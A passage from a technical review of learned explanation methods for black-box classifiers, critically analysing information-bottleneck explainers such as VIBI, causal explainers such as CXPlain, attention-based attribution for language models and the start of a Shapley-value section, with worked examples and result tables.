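In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (2000) define the relevant information in a signal as the information it gives about something else. In a photograph of a face, for example, it could be whatever helps to name the person. They look for a short code for the signal that keeps as much of this information as possible. If *X* is the signal, *Y* the thing of interest and *T* the code, the best code maximises

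$$I(T;Y)-\beta\,I(X;T).$$

β is the penalty for each bit of information the code contains about the signal. No code is better than a complete copy of the signal when β is 0, but if β is very high, the best code is empty.

In the three-bit example, a copy of all three features takes 3 bits and carries 0.53 bits of information about the label. A code that records only whether the model's output is 0.9 or 0.1 takes 1 bit and carries the same amount of information about the label, so it scores better under any positive penalty per bit. But it would be worthless as an explanation because it only repeats the output. A bottleneck explainer therefore has to build its code from the input's features.

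Mutual information is hard to compute for images or text. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced both terms with bounds that a neural network can optimise. For *I*(*T*;*Y*) they use the lower bound familiar from L2X. The obstacle in *I*(*X*;*T*) is the overall distribution of codes across all inputs, which nobody can calculate. They substitute a simple distribution *r*, chosen in advance:

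$$I(X;T)\le \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(t\mid x)\,\|\,r(t)\big)\big].$$

The bound is exact when *r* matches the real distribution of codes. Otherwise it is too high by the KL divergence between the two.

Alemi and colleagues used this to train classifiers, not to explain them. Their error rate on handwritten digits was 1.13%, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network. The error rate rose sharply once β passed about 0.01. At that value, the code carried less than log<sub>2</sub> 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, too few to tell ten digits apart.

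### How VIBI works

VIBI comes from Bang, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach*. Their explainer doesn't select single pixels or letters, which mean little to a person. It selects chunks, such as words, sentences or square patches of an image. The rest of the design is L2X's, including the Gumbel-softmax relaxation and the jointly trained predictor. If *z* is the mask that keeps *k* chunks, *t* the input *x* with its unselected parts blanked, and *y* the black-box output, the objective is

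$$I(t,y)-\beta\,I(x,t).$$

The first term gets the usual lower bound. For the second, Bang and colleagues use the fact that *t* depends only on *x* and *z*, and derive

$$I(x,t)\le I(x,z)+H(x),$$

where *H*(*x*) is the entropy of the input. No explainer can change *H*(*x*), so they drop it. They then bound *I*(*x*,*z*) as Alemi and colleagues do, which leaves the objective that VIBI maximises in training:

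$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y\mid x\odot z)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z\mid x)\,\|\,r(z)\big)\big].$$

The first part is L2X's objective, so L2X is VIBI with β = 0.

### What the brevity term charges for

The dropped constant matters because *I*(*x*,*t*) can never exceed *H*(*x*), whatever the explainer does. VIBI's bound only adds *I*(*x*,*z*) to that limit, so lowering *I*(*x*,*z*) need not lower *I*(*x*,*t*).

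When a blanked input shows which parts are missing, both the choice of chunks and their contents give information about the original. VIBI's bound keeps the information from the choice and replaces the information from the contents with a constant. In effect, the term penalizes the explainer for letting its selection vary with the input, so an explainer that picks the same chunks every time incurs no penalty, however much those chunks reveal.

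In the three-bit example with *k* = 1, always keeping *a* incurs no penalty and yields 0.12 bits about the label. Keeping *a* when *c* = 1 and *b* when *c* = 0 incurs a penalty of β, because the choice reveals *c*, a fair coin flip that carries 1 bit. This selection yields 0.53 bits about the label to a predictor that sees which feature the explainer kept. Varying the selection is therefore better when 0.53 − β > 0.12, or β is below about 0.41.

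A partly random selection can do better than either rule. Suppose that nine times in ten the explainer keeps the feature that the label follows, and otherwise keeps the other one. The choice now reveals only 0.53 bits about the input, and the predictor still gets 0.42 bits about the label. At β = 0.41 this rule scores 0.20, while the two strict rules score 0.12. But the selection is random only in training. The finished explainer returns the *k* chunks with the highest probabilities, which here always means the feature with probability 0.9, so the user gets the varying selection that the term penalizes.

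All of this assumes that *r* equals the average distribution of selections. Bang and colleagues require only that *r* make the divergence easy to compute, and a uniform *r* changes the result. The divergence is then log<sub>2</sub> 3 ≈ 1.58 bits both for always keeping *a* and for switching between *a* and *b*, because both rules put all the probability on one feature for any given input. Switching therefore scores better at every β. The term now penalizes certainty about the selection, whether or not the selection varies across inputs. The GitHub user willisk, who independently re-implemented VIBI, similarly says that the extra term in effect raises the entropy of the selection and is the only difference from L2X. *Explanation-based Counterfactual Retraining(XCR)* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives the same description.

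Bang and colleagues use the brevity term for a different purpose, to discourage repetition. They compare "great, great" with "great, thought-provoking" as explanations of a positive review in which "great" occurs often. Both contain two words, so a word limit can't separate them. They argue that the repetitive pair has more mutual information with the review, and that the brevity term will therefore favour the other pair.

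The mathematics seems to imply the opposite. If the three-bit example gains a fourth feature *d* that always copies *a*, keeping *a* and *d* reveals 1 bit about the input, while keeping *a* and *b* reveals 2. The exact term *I*(*x*,*t*) therefore penalizes the redundant pair less, just as a second "great" reveals less about a review than a new word would. The other half of the objective favors *a* and *b*, which carry 0.27 bits about the label, over *a* and *d*, which carry 0.12. VIBI's version of the brevity term treats both pairs the same, because a fixed choice of which features to keep reveals nothing about the input.

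Penalizing *I*(*x*,*z*) could still be useful for a reason Bang and colleagues don't give. The choice of features can itself pass information to the predictor, as *Hide&Seek* (2026) proves for selectors that blank features, and *I*(*x*,*z*) is an upper limit on how much information passes this way.

### What leaks through a soft mask

Bang and colleagues measure fidelity by how often the predictor's answer matches the black box's, using two kinds of mask. Approximator fidelity uses the soft masks from training, in which unselected chunks have small weights instead of zeros. Rationale fidelity uses a hard mask that keeps the top *k* chunks and sets the rest to zero.

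The difference matters because only the hard mask tests the explanation a user would see. A Gumbel-softmax draw can leave other chunks faintly visible. In the worked example at temperature 1, the winning feature had a weight of 0.60 and the runner-up 0.36, and a network can easily read an image patch at a third of its brightness. Approximator fidelity is also lenient because the predictor's answer is an average over 12 random draws of the mask, and different draws can select different chunks, as the supplement to an earlier version of the paper explains (Bang, Xie and colleagues, 2019).

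The table gives the percentage of matching answers for a film review classifier and a handwritten digit classifier.

| Chunks kept | L2X, soft mask | VIBI, soft mask | L2X, hard mask | VIBI, hard mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews: 1 sentence | 87.6 | 87.7 | 72.7 | 73.1 |
| Reviews: 5 words | 73.8 | 74.4 | 63.8 | 65.7 |
| Reviews: 1 group of 5 words | 75.9 | 76.4 | 60.1 | 63.2 |
| Reviews: 3 groups of 5 words | 83.3 | 83.5 | 69.4 | 66.0 |
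| Digits: 4 patches of 4×4 pixels | 95.3 | 94.8 | 65.0 | 77.5 |
| Digits: 6 patches of 4×4 pixels | 95.7 | 95.6 | 51.1 | 70.1 |
| Digits: 10 patches of 4×4 pixels | 96.5 | 96.7 | 83.5 | 93.3 |

With soft masks, the methods score almost the same. Hard masks lower every score, and on digits they lower L2X's much more than VIBI's. Bang and colleagues conclude that the brevity term helps information flow through the selected chunks alone. On reviews, VIBI's advantage is small, and L2X does better with three groups of five words.

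The predictor trained on soft masks, so part of the fall may come from hard masks being slightly unfamiliar inputs rather than from leaks. This might explain why L2X did worse with six patches than with four, although six can hold more information.

Bang and colleagues trained each method three times and reported the best run. Their confidence intervals, less than one percentage point either way, are about as wide as the number of test inputs alone would make them, so they don't show how much the results vary from run to run. The supplement suggests the variation is large. With six patches, the score under a hard mask was 51.1% at β = 0 and 85.8% at β = 0.001, then between 69% and 73% for every value tested from 0.01 to 100. With four patches, it was 65.0% at β = 0, 65.0% at β = 0.01 and 77.5% at β = 0.1. If β really controlled how heavily information was penalised, raising it 10,000-fold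 should have had a clearer effect. Even β = 100 did little damage, which is less surprising given that only the ranking of chunks matters after training. Liu and colleagues saw similar jumps on small colour photographs. With 32 patches, VIBI's accuracy was 75.8% at β = 0.001, 33.4% at 0.01 and 73.7% at 0.1.

VIBI did clearly worse than L2X in an outside comparison. Vo and colleagues tuned both methods, kept ten words from each text and gave these words to the black box itself instead of the predictor. Averaged over five training runs, the black box repeated its original answer for film reviews 56.8% of the time with VIBI's words and 84.8% with L2X's. The corresponding averages were 67.3% and 75.3% for hate speech, and 66.6% and 90.1% for news topics. Neither method trains the black box to handle missing words, so both were at the same disadvantage.

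Vo and colleagues also measured brevity by counting the clusters of duplicate or related words among the ten selected words. On film reviews, VIBI's selections averaged 3.9 clusters and L2X's averaged 2.5. VIBI's selections were therefore less repetitive, as Bang and colleagues wanted, but Vo and colleagues count this against VIBI because they consider an explanation made of near-synonyms briefer. Some of the variety was also uninformative, since stop words (common words such as "the") and punctuation made up 31% of VIBI's selections, compared with 13% of L2X's.

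### Human tests and a medical application

Bang and colleagues also showed crowd workers five key words from each review and asked whether the sentiment was positive, negative or neutral. The workers' answers matched the black-box output 44.7% of the time with VIBI's words, 35.6% with L2X's, 34.2% with a gradient map's and 33.8% with LIME's. Random guessing would give 33%.

The breakdown in the supplement qualifies VIBI's lead. Workers answered "neutral" for 46% of L2X's explanations but only 22% of VIBI's, so VIBI's words more often suggested a sentiment to them. But when workers did choose between positive and negative, they agreed with the black box less often with VIBI's words (57%) than with L2X's (65%).

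For digits, 16 graduate students rated the highlighted patches from 0 to 5. VIBI averaged 3.5, about the same as a gradient map, while L2X averaged 1.9 and LIME 1.4. The students were told to give the top score only to patches that concisely capture the key characteristic of the digit. Their ratings therefore measure how well the patches characterize the digit, but a classifier may well rely on something else.

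The most practical test used T-cell receptors, proteins that immune cells use to recognise fragments of tumours and viruses. The black box predicted which receptor binds to which fragment. It found 79% of the true pairs in VDJdb, the database it was trained on, but only 40% in another, IEDB. Bang and colleagues looked for pairs of receptors, one from each database, that bind the same fragment and in which VIBI highlighted the same amino acids in the same positions. The black box gave significantly higher scores to the IEDB receptors with such a match than to the rest, both overall and for five of the six fragments that the databases share. Bang and colleagues conclude that a user can safely accept a positive prediction when the explanations match.

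The IEDB data can't support the word "safely" because every pair in it binds, so a higher score was always closer to the truth. Testing whether a matching explanation protects against false positives would have required pairs that don't bind.

### A bottleneck inside the network

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, put the bottleneck inside the classifier. They take the activations *R* at an intermediate layer of a trained image network and replace part of each one with random noise ε of the same mean and variance:

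$$Z=\lambda R+(1-\lambda)\,\varepsilon.$$

The signal passes unchanged where λ = 1 and is replaced entirely by noise where λ = 0. The method searches for values of λ that keep the classification correct while letting through as little information as possible. It measures this information as the KL divergence between the distribution of *Z* for this image and the distribution of pure noise. For an activation one standard deviation above its mean, an even mixture of signal and noise lets through 0.64 bits, and a mixture with 90% signal lets through 3.2 bits. Adding up the information at each position gives a heatmap in bits.

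Unlike VIBI's term, this one penalizes content. It is an upper bound on the information that passes, so a position where the term is zero passes none, and Schulz and colleagues can guarantee that the network doesn't need that position to classify the image correctly. They add that the network may still use the position when there is no noise. The guarantee applies to positions in the chosen layer, each of which already combines many neighbouring pixels.

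One version, the Per-Sample Bottleneck, optimises λ for each image separately, which takes 100 runs of the model. The other, the Readout Bottleneck, is a learned explainer. It trains a small network once on the whole training set, and that network then predicts λ from the classifier's activations in a single pass. The Readout Bottleneck isn't a black-box method, since it needs access to those activations.

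Schulz and colleagues compared both with other attribution methods, including the popular gradient methods Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM, on two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG-16. To compute the degradation score, they blanked each image tile by tile, once starting with the most important tiles and once with the least important. The score is the area between the two resulting curves of the classifier's output, so higher is better. The box score is the share of the highest-scored pixels that fall inside a box drawn around the object.

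| Method | Degradation, ResNet-50 | Degradation, VGG-16 | Box, ResNet-50 | Box, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-Sample Bottleneck | 0.572 | 0.582 | 0.620 | 0.593 |
| Readout Bottleneck | 0.536 | 0.490 | 0.484 | 0.437 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.565 | 0.555 | 0.468 | 0.419 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | 0.510 | 0.465 | 0.399 |
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

Both versions use the same noise and measure of information, so the gap between their scores is a fairly clean estimate of what is lost when one network has to explain every image. On the box score, this loss removes most of the Per-Sample version's lead over Guided Grad-CAM. Schulz and colleagues chose their settings using the degradation score, so the box score is the fairer comparison with other methods. They generally recommend the Per-Sample version.

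### Bottleneck explainers of 2025 and 2026

Recent work uses the bottleneck in both ways. *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* (2025) follows Schulz and colleagues' optimisation for models that relate images to text. TimeX++, from Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, is closer to VIBI. Its explainer gives each value in a time series, such as a heart trace, a probability π of being kept. The brevity term compares π with a fixed probability *r*:

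$$\pi\log\frac{\pi}{r}+(1-\pi)\log\frac{1-\pi}{1-r}.$$

For attributions, Zheng and colleagues set *r* = 0.5 by default. At that value the term enforces neither sparse nor definite masks, although they describe it as enforcing both. The penalty is 1 bit for keeping a value with certainty, 1 bit for dropping it with certainty, and zero for keeping it with probability 0.5. For counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that change the model's prediction, they use *r* = 0.1. The penalty is then 3.3 bits for keeping a value and 0.15 bits for dropping it, so the term does penalize larger masks.

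The more important change in TimeX++ is probably that it fills the gaps left by the mask with values drawn from the data. A generator network then smooths the result into a realistic series, which goes to the black box itself. This reduces the problem of off-distribution inputs and requires no jointly trained predictor. However, the generator receives the whole original series along with the mask, and only a penalty for straying from the filled-in version discourages it from restoring evidence the mask removed.

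On four synthetic data sets and a set of heart traces, TimeX++ found the relevant values more accurately than six other methods. Its score for combined precision and recall on the heart traces was 0.66, compared with 0.47 for the next best method, its predecessor TimeX. On other real data, Zheng and colleagues removed the 10% of values that TimeX++ ranked highest and measured how well the classifier still worked. For brain recordings of epilepsy, the classifier's AUROC was 0.845 when they replaced the removed values with averages and 0.355 when they replaced them with zeros. Removing the values ranked highest by an older method, Dynamask, lowered the AUROC more than this with averages and very slightly less with zeros.

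Other researchers build the bottleneck into the model that makes the predictions. In *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026), a forecasting model produces its own mask. On one standard data set, the mask had a fidelity score of 0.689, compared with 0.650 for the best separate explainer applied to the same model. The mask also excluded a decoy planted in another test.

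*Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Visual Recognition* (2025) starts from the observation that an explainer can only reveal evidence the classifier has encoded. It adds a bottleneck to the training of image classifiers and leaves the explainers unchanged. With a ResNet-50 classifier and three data sets of closely related categories, all six explainers tested became better on average at locating the object. The method requires training a new classifier, so it can't explain one already in use.

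## Learning the effect of removing a feature: causal explainers

L2X, INVASE and VIBI train an explainer to keep features from which a second network can recover the output. Other explainers learn from measurements of how much the black box's output changes when part of an input is hidden. After training on many such measurements, they can predict the change for new inputs.

### A network that draws masks

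Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, trained a network to mark the part of a photograph that a classifier needs to recognise a given class. They define this part in two ways, as the smallest region that alone allows a confident classification (the smallest sufficient region) and as the smallest region whose removal prevents one (the smallest destroying region). In their photograph of seals, the sufficient region showed only one seal, with part of its face and whiskers, and the classifier was still over 90% confident. The destroying region was much larger because it had to cover all the evidence for seals.

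In the three-bit example, when the input is *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 1 and hidden bits are replaced with zeros, the sufficient region is *a* and *c* together. Hiding either one alone changes the prediction.

The network receives an image *x* and a class *y*, and outputs a mask *M* with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Training minimises

$$\lambda_1\mathrm{TV}(M)+\lambda_2\mathrm{AV}(M)-\log f_y\big(\Phi(x,M)\big)+\lambda_3 f_y\big(\Phi(x,1-M)\big)^{\lambda_4}.$$

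Here *f<sub>y</sub>* is the classifier's probability for the class, and Φ(*x*, *M*) is the image with everything outside the mask replaced. The first term penalizes differences between neighbouring mask values, and the second keeps the mask small by penalizing its average value. The third rewards masks that leave enough of the image for the classifier to recognise the class. The fourth penalizes any probability the classifier still gives the class after the masked region is removed. Dabkowski and Gal set the exponent λ<sub>4</sub> to 0.3, which makes small probabilities count. Raised to that power, 0.1 becomes 0.50 and 0.01 becomes 0.25.

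A mask can satisfy this objective without marking anything important. Dabkowski and Gal show one that changes a photograph of a cat almost invisibly but stops the classifier from recognising a tabby cat. The smoothness term discourages such masks. Randomly switching the replacement between a strong blur and a plain colour with noise also discourages them, because the network can't adapt to either.

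The network also ignored the requested class and always masked the dominant object. In 30% of training cases, Dabkowski and Gal therefore supplied a false class and applied only the area penalty, which made an empty mask the best output.

The trained network processes over 100 images per second. For the classifier GoogLeNet, a box around its mask failed to match the box around the object on 36.9% of images, compared with 41.7% for a gradient map, 43.1% for masks optimised separately for each image, and 46.3% for a fixed box in the centre. Here one network for all images did better than separate optimisation, unlike in the comparison by Schulz and colleagues. Dabkowski and Gal argue that this is because separate optimisation overfits to each image and needs heavy smoothing, which blurs the mask.

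But the test measures whether the mask finds the object, not whether it finds what the classifier uses. Dabkowski and Gal mention a classifier that recognises polar bears by the snow. A faithful mask would cover the snow and fail the test. Their network also contains a ResNet-50 pretrained to classify the same kind of photographs, so it may locate objects regardless of which classifier it explains. A version without this pretraining also produced recognisable masks on small photographs, but Dabkowski and Gal judged those masks by eye.

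### From Granger's idea of cause to a training target

Dabkowski and Gal's method needs the classifier's gradients during training, but CXPlain (Schwab and Karlen, 2019) needs only the classifier's outputs. CXPlain borrows a definition of cause that the economist Clive Granger proposed in 1969 for time series. Under this definition, one series causes another if we can predict the second better with all available information than with all of it except the first.

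Schwab and Karlen note that this definition assumes that the available variables include every relevant one and that the cause comes before the effect. Economists often can't be sure of either. *A review of the Granger-causality fallacy* (Maziarz, 2015) gives the example of companies that foresee inflation and stock up before prices rise, so that their purchases seem to cause the inflation. Schwab and Karlen argue that both assumptions hold for a model, because the input always precedes the output and, on deterministic hardware, nothing else influences the output.

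To build a training target, CXPlain runs the black box on an input and computes its loss ε<sub>*X*</sub> against the true label. It then masks feature *i*, usually with zero or the feature's mean, and computes the loss again. The effect of the feature is the rise in loss:

$$\Delta\varepsilon_i=\varepsilon_{X\setminus\{i\}}-\varepsilon_X.$$

Dividing each effect by the sum of all effects gives the target importances,

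$$\omega_i=\frac{\Delta\varepsilon_i}{\sum_j\Delta\varepsilon_j}.$$

The explainer receives the unmasked input and outputs one score per feature. A softmax layer makes the scores positive and scales them to sum to one. Training minimises the KL divergence between the targets and these scores.

Computing the targets for *N* training inputs with *p* features takes *N*(*p* + 1) model calls. Schwab and Karlen divide each photograph into 196 blocks, so one target takes 197 calls. They allowed LIME and Kernel SHAP 10,000 altered copies per image. They also note that anyone who has the true label can use the target as the explanation. The explainer is needed when the label is unknown or 197 calls take too long.

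CXPlain's objective comes from *Granger-causal Attentive Mixtures of Experts* (Schwab, Miladinovic and Karlen, 2018), which describes a network that both predicts and explains. For each feature, that network has an extra predictor trained without that feature. CXPlain avoids training these predictors by masking the inputs of a finished model, but the masked inputs may be unlike the data the model was trained on.

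### The three-bit example with zeros

The table applies CXPlain's formula to four inputs, with zero as the mask value and losses in bits. In each case the label is the more likely one, so the loss before masking is 0.15 bits. If masking flips the output, the loss rises by 3.17 bits to 3.32.

| Input (*a*, *b*, *c*) | Label | Rise in loss for *a*, *b*, *c* | Importance of *a*, *b*, *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
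| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 3.17, 0, 3.17 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 3.17, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 3.17 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | undefined |

For the first input, CXPlain gives credit to the control-flow feature *c*, which jointly trained selectors can leave out. For the second, it gives *c* no credit because *a* and *b* agree, so the output is the same whichever one the label follows. That is correct for this output, but *c* is still the reason *a* gets credit and *b* doesn't.

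The third result is wrong. The label follows *a*, but *a* is already zero, so replacing it with zero changes nothing. For the fourth input and two others of the eight, no masking has any effect, and the formula divides zero by zero. The softmax would still distribute a full unit of importance among the features.

Averaging over both values of the masked bit solves this problem. For the input (0, 1, 1), hiding *a* then gives an output of 0.5 and raises the loss by 0.85 bits, to 1 bit. Hiding *c* raises the loss by the same amount, so the importances become 0.5, 0 and 0.5. Schwab and Karlen say that masking based on a feature's distribution could be more principled, but they suggest masking with zeros or means for most data.

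### Two copies of the same evidence

Suppose the input has a fourth feature, *d*, that always copies *a*, and that the model treats *a* as 1 if either copy is 1. For *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 1, *d* = 1, masking either *a* or *d* alone has no effect because the other copy is still there. All the importance goes to *c*, even though masking both copies would flip the output.

Conditional averaging doesn't help. The visible copy determines the hidden one, so the procedure always fills in the correct value, and *a* gets no credit even if the model uses only *a*.

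Schwab and colleagues say that their definition naturally handles combinations of features by giving each the same credit. This is true when the prediction needs both features, as with *a* and *c* in the first row of the table. When either feature is enough on its own, both get zero credit.

Redundant variables are a known problem in time-series research. Angelini, de Tommaso and colleagues (2009), in *Redundant variables and Granger causality*, found that they make the standard analysis underestimate causes. *Synergetic and redundant information flow detected by unnormalized Granger causality* (2015) adds that variables that work only in combination don't have this problem, and recommends grouping redundant ones. According to Maziarz, Granger excluded redundancy with one of his 1980 axioms, which states that the available information contains no variable that others fully determine. Schwab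 and Karlen's two assumptions don't include this one, and images and texts often violate it.

Grouping pixels into blocks, as CXPlain does, helps when duplicate features are next to each other, but not when a photograph has two seals at opposite ends or a review contains "great" twice. Dabkowski and Gal's network can mask both seals at once, and Shapley values account for interacting features by averaging over many subsets of features.

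### Unseen labels and negative effects

CXPlain computes its training targets from the true label, but the explainer isn't given that label. If the same input can have different labels, the explainer must output the same importance scores for all of them.

Suppose a model gives label 1 a probability of 0.6. Hiding one feature raises this to 0.9, and hiding another lowers it to 0.3. If the true label is 1, the effects on the log loss are −0.58 and 1.00 bits, respectively. If it is 0, they are 2.00 and −0.81 bits. So each feature helps the model under one label and harms it under the other.

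Schwab and Karlen describe the normalised importances as lying between 0 and 1, but the formula guarantees this only when no two effects have opposite signs. For label 1 it gives −1.41 and 2.41, which cannot be the target of a KL divergence. One remedy is to set negative effects to zero, which makes the target (0, 1) for label 1 and (1, 0) for label 0. If label 1 actually occurs 60% of the time, the explainer that minimises the average divergence outputs (0.4, 0.6), which matches neither target.

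When all the effects are negative, normalisation cancels the signs. In the three-bit example, the input (1, 0, 1) has label 0 one time in ten. Masking *a* or *c* then reduces the loss by 3.17 bits, and dividing by the negative total gives 0.5, 0, 0.5 again. The features get the same importances when they raise the loss as when they lower it. Normalisation also discards the size of the effects, so an input on which no feature has much effect can have the same explanation as one on which a single feature determines the prediction.

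Using the model's predicted class instead of the true label would make the target depend only on the input and the model. This would also be better suited to explaining the model, but features could still have effects of opposite signs.

### How accurate and fast CXPlain was

Schwab and Karlen tested CXPlain on two classifiers. One told handwritten 8s from 3s with 99.85% accuracy, and the other told gorillas from zebras in ImageNet photographs with 96.73%. For 100 test images in each task, they masked the pixels that each method ranked highest, the top 10% for digits and the top 30% for photographs. Each method's score was the resulting fall in the classifier's log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so a larger fall meant a better ranking.

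On digits, CXPlain with a U-net, an architecture designed for dividing images into regions, was about as good as DeepSHAP. DeepSHAP was the best of the other methods, but it needs access to the classifier's internals. CXPlain with a plain network did significantly worse. On photographs, CXPlain significantly outperformed LIME, the best of the other methods on that task. On both tasks, it was much faster than LIME and Kernel SHAP and about as fast as gradient methods. The U-nets trained in about eight minutes for digits and six for photographs, not counting the time to compute the targets.

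The comparison may favour CXPlain in two ways. First, the test measures how the classifier reacts to masked pixels, which is close to what CXPlain learns to predict, although the test masks many blocks together and the training targets come from masking one at a time. Second, Schwab and Karlen put all methods on one scale by taking the absolute values of their scores, but LIME and SHAP give negative scores to evidence against a class. If the ranking used absolute values, strong evidence against the class would have been among the first pixels masked, and masking it raises the log-odds.

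### Uncertainty from an ensemble

A learned explainer does not indicate when its answer is a poor guess. Schwab and Karlen address this with bootstrap ensembles. They train *M* explainers, each on a new training set drawn at random, with repeats, from the original and of the same size. A feature's importance is the median of its *M* scores, and its uncertainty is the distance between their 5th and 95th percentiles.

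To check these uncertainties on digit images, they ranked the pixels by how much masking each one changed the log-odds and compared this ranking with the explainer's. Among the 2.5% of pixels with the largest measured effect, the uncertainties from five explainers correlated with the ranking errors significantly more strongly than random numbers did. With 100 explainers, the correlation was significantly stronger than with five. But one such explainer took almost five minutes to train, so training 100 in sequence would take about eight hours, and each explanation would then need 100 forward passes.

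The ensemble can reveal only errors that vary between its members. In the three-bit example with zero-masking, every member learns from the same wrong target for the input (0, 1, 1). They would all assign no importance to *a*, so the reported uncertainty would be close to zero.

### In what sense the explanations are causal

*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) uses a lawn sprinkler to explain the difference between observing and intervening. We can infer something about the season, and so about the rain, from seeing that the sprinkler ran for ten minutes, but not from turning it on ourselves. Masking a feature is like turning on the sprinkler ourselves, because it sets the feature's value regardless of what usually goes with it.

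CXPlain's targets therefore come from real interventions, which are better evidence of cause than Granger had. But the interventions are on the model, so Schwab and Karlen call a feature a cause only in the sense that it improved the model's predictive performance, which doesn't indicate a causal relationship in the world. If a classifier recognises polar bears by the snow, CXPlain can correctly assign importance to the snow, even though snow doesn't cause an animal to be a polar bear.

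Even within the model, the causal claim is weaker for a new input, because the trained explainer only predicts the effect of removing a feature, without removing it and rerunning the classifier.

### Causes that are not features

In *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020) object to removing features directly because the altered inputs may be impossible. Their example is a loan applicant who is told that a negative number of late payments would have secured the loan.

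Their method trains a generative model that builds realistic inputs from a few independent numbers, called latent factors. The factors fall into two groups, α and β. Training maximises

$$I(\alpha;Y)+\lambda\,\mathcal{D},$$

where *Y* is the classifier's output and 𝒟 measures how closely the generated inputs resemble real data. The α factors should therefore control the output, while β accounts for everything else. A user varies one α factor and looks at how the generated image and the output change. Mutual information normally measures only association. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prove that it equals a measure of causal influence here because the factors are independent in their model, and they acknowledge that the causal reading depends on this modelling choice. Unlike CXPlain, their method explains the output and not the true class.

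Latent factors can express patterns that no mask can, such as a change of shape, but they don't directly show which features mattered. In the three-bit example, α could be the value of whichever bit the label follows, and β could consist of the other bit and *c*. These three values are independent fair coin flips that together determine the input, and α alone carries the full 0.53 bits about the label. So *c* would count as a factor without causal influence, even though it determines whether changing α changes *a* or *b*.

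### Language models that predict the effects of their inputs

Removing parts of the input is especially expensive with large language models, because every removal requires another run on a long text. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, train a small explainer, AT2, to predict the effect on the probability of the model's response. It uses the model's attention weights, which control how strongly each earlier token (a word or part of one) feeds into the next. These weights come from many separate units called heads. AT2 learns one coefficient θ<sub>*h*</sub> per head, and the score of a passage *i* is

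$$w_i=\sum_h\theta_h\,\mathrm{Attn}_h(i).$$

Training removes each token with probability 0.5, so the explainer learns from random subsets rather than single removals. This helps when a fact occurs twice and the model still gives the response if either copy remains. Single removals would give both copies a score of zero, because the other copy is always present. In random subsets, the model always gives the response when a particular copy is kept, but only half the time when it is removed, so a linear model fitted to these results gives each copy a score of 0.5. AT2 can reproduce such scores only to the extent that the attention weights reflect them.

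Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the language model. After that, each explanation takes less than half the time of one run and is about as accurate as a separate linear model fitted to at least 32 removals for each response. Simply averaging the attention weights was much less reliable. AT2 needs access to the attention weights, so it isn't a black-box method.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model as the explainer, which answers in words. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A", then removed the hint and recorded whether the answer changed and to what. They trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict both. It got both right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama-3.1-8B after the same training. Without the training, Qwen3-8B got both right 8.9% of the time and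 predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, although about half the answers did change.

Li and colleagues interpret the gap between the two trained models as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can use its own internals to explain itself better than another model can. A simpler explanation may be that the copy can predict what the original would answer without the hint by answering the question itself, since it will tend to make the same mistakes.

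In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no privileged access in a broader test. An AI agent looked for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. One model misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only one of 30. The researchers then trained models to predict from a transcript whether a given edit would change the behaviour. They trained both Qwen3-8B and a Llama model on data about Qwen3-8B, and repeated the experiment with data about the Llama model. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as that other model predicted its own.

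The training carried over to new situations, including questions with hints, which were not part of it. On new investigations, the trained models came close to Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had only the transcript and no special training. Karvonen and colleagues note that anyone who already has a particular edit in mind can run it. An explanation in the model's own words would be more useful, since it could name a cause that nobody had thought to test. But when they trained models to write such explanations, the explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits and misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

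## Sharing credit among features: learned Shapley values

CXPlain removes one feature at a time, so when two features duplicate each other, it credits neither. Shapley values avoid this problem by measuring what a feature adds to every possible combination of the others. Computing them exactly takes a number of model runs that doubles with each extra feature. FastSHAP trains a network to estimate the values in a single pass.

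### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley introduced Shapley values in 1953 as a fair way to divide the profits of a joint venture. Suppose the members join one at a time, and each earns the change in profit their joining causes. A member's Shapley value is their average earnings over all possible joining orders. When Shapley values are used to explain a classifier, the features are the members and the probability of one class is the profit.

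In the three-bit example, suppose the input is *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 1 and the label to explain is 1. The profit is the expected output given the features known so far. With nothing known, it is 0.5. Knowing only *a* raises it to 0.7, knowing only *b* lowers it to 0.3, and knowing only *c* leaves it at 0.5. The pair *a* and *c* gives 0.9, the other two pairs each give 0.5, and all three features give 0.9. The table shows how much each feature adds to the profit in each order.

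| Joining order | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| *a*, *c*, *b* | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| *b*, *a*, *c* | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| *b*, *c*, *a* | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
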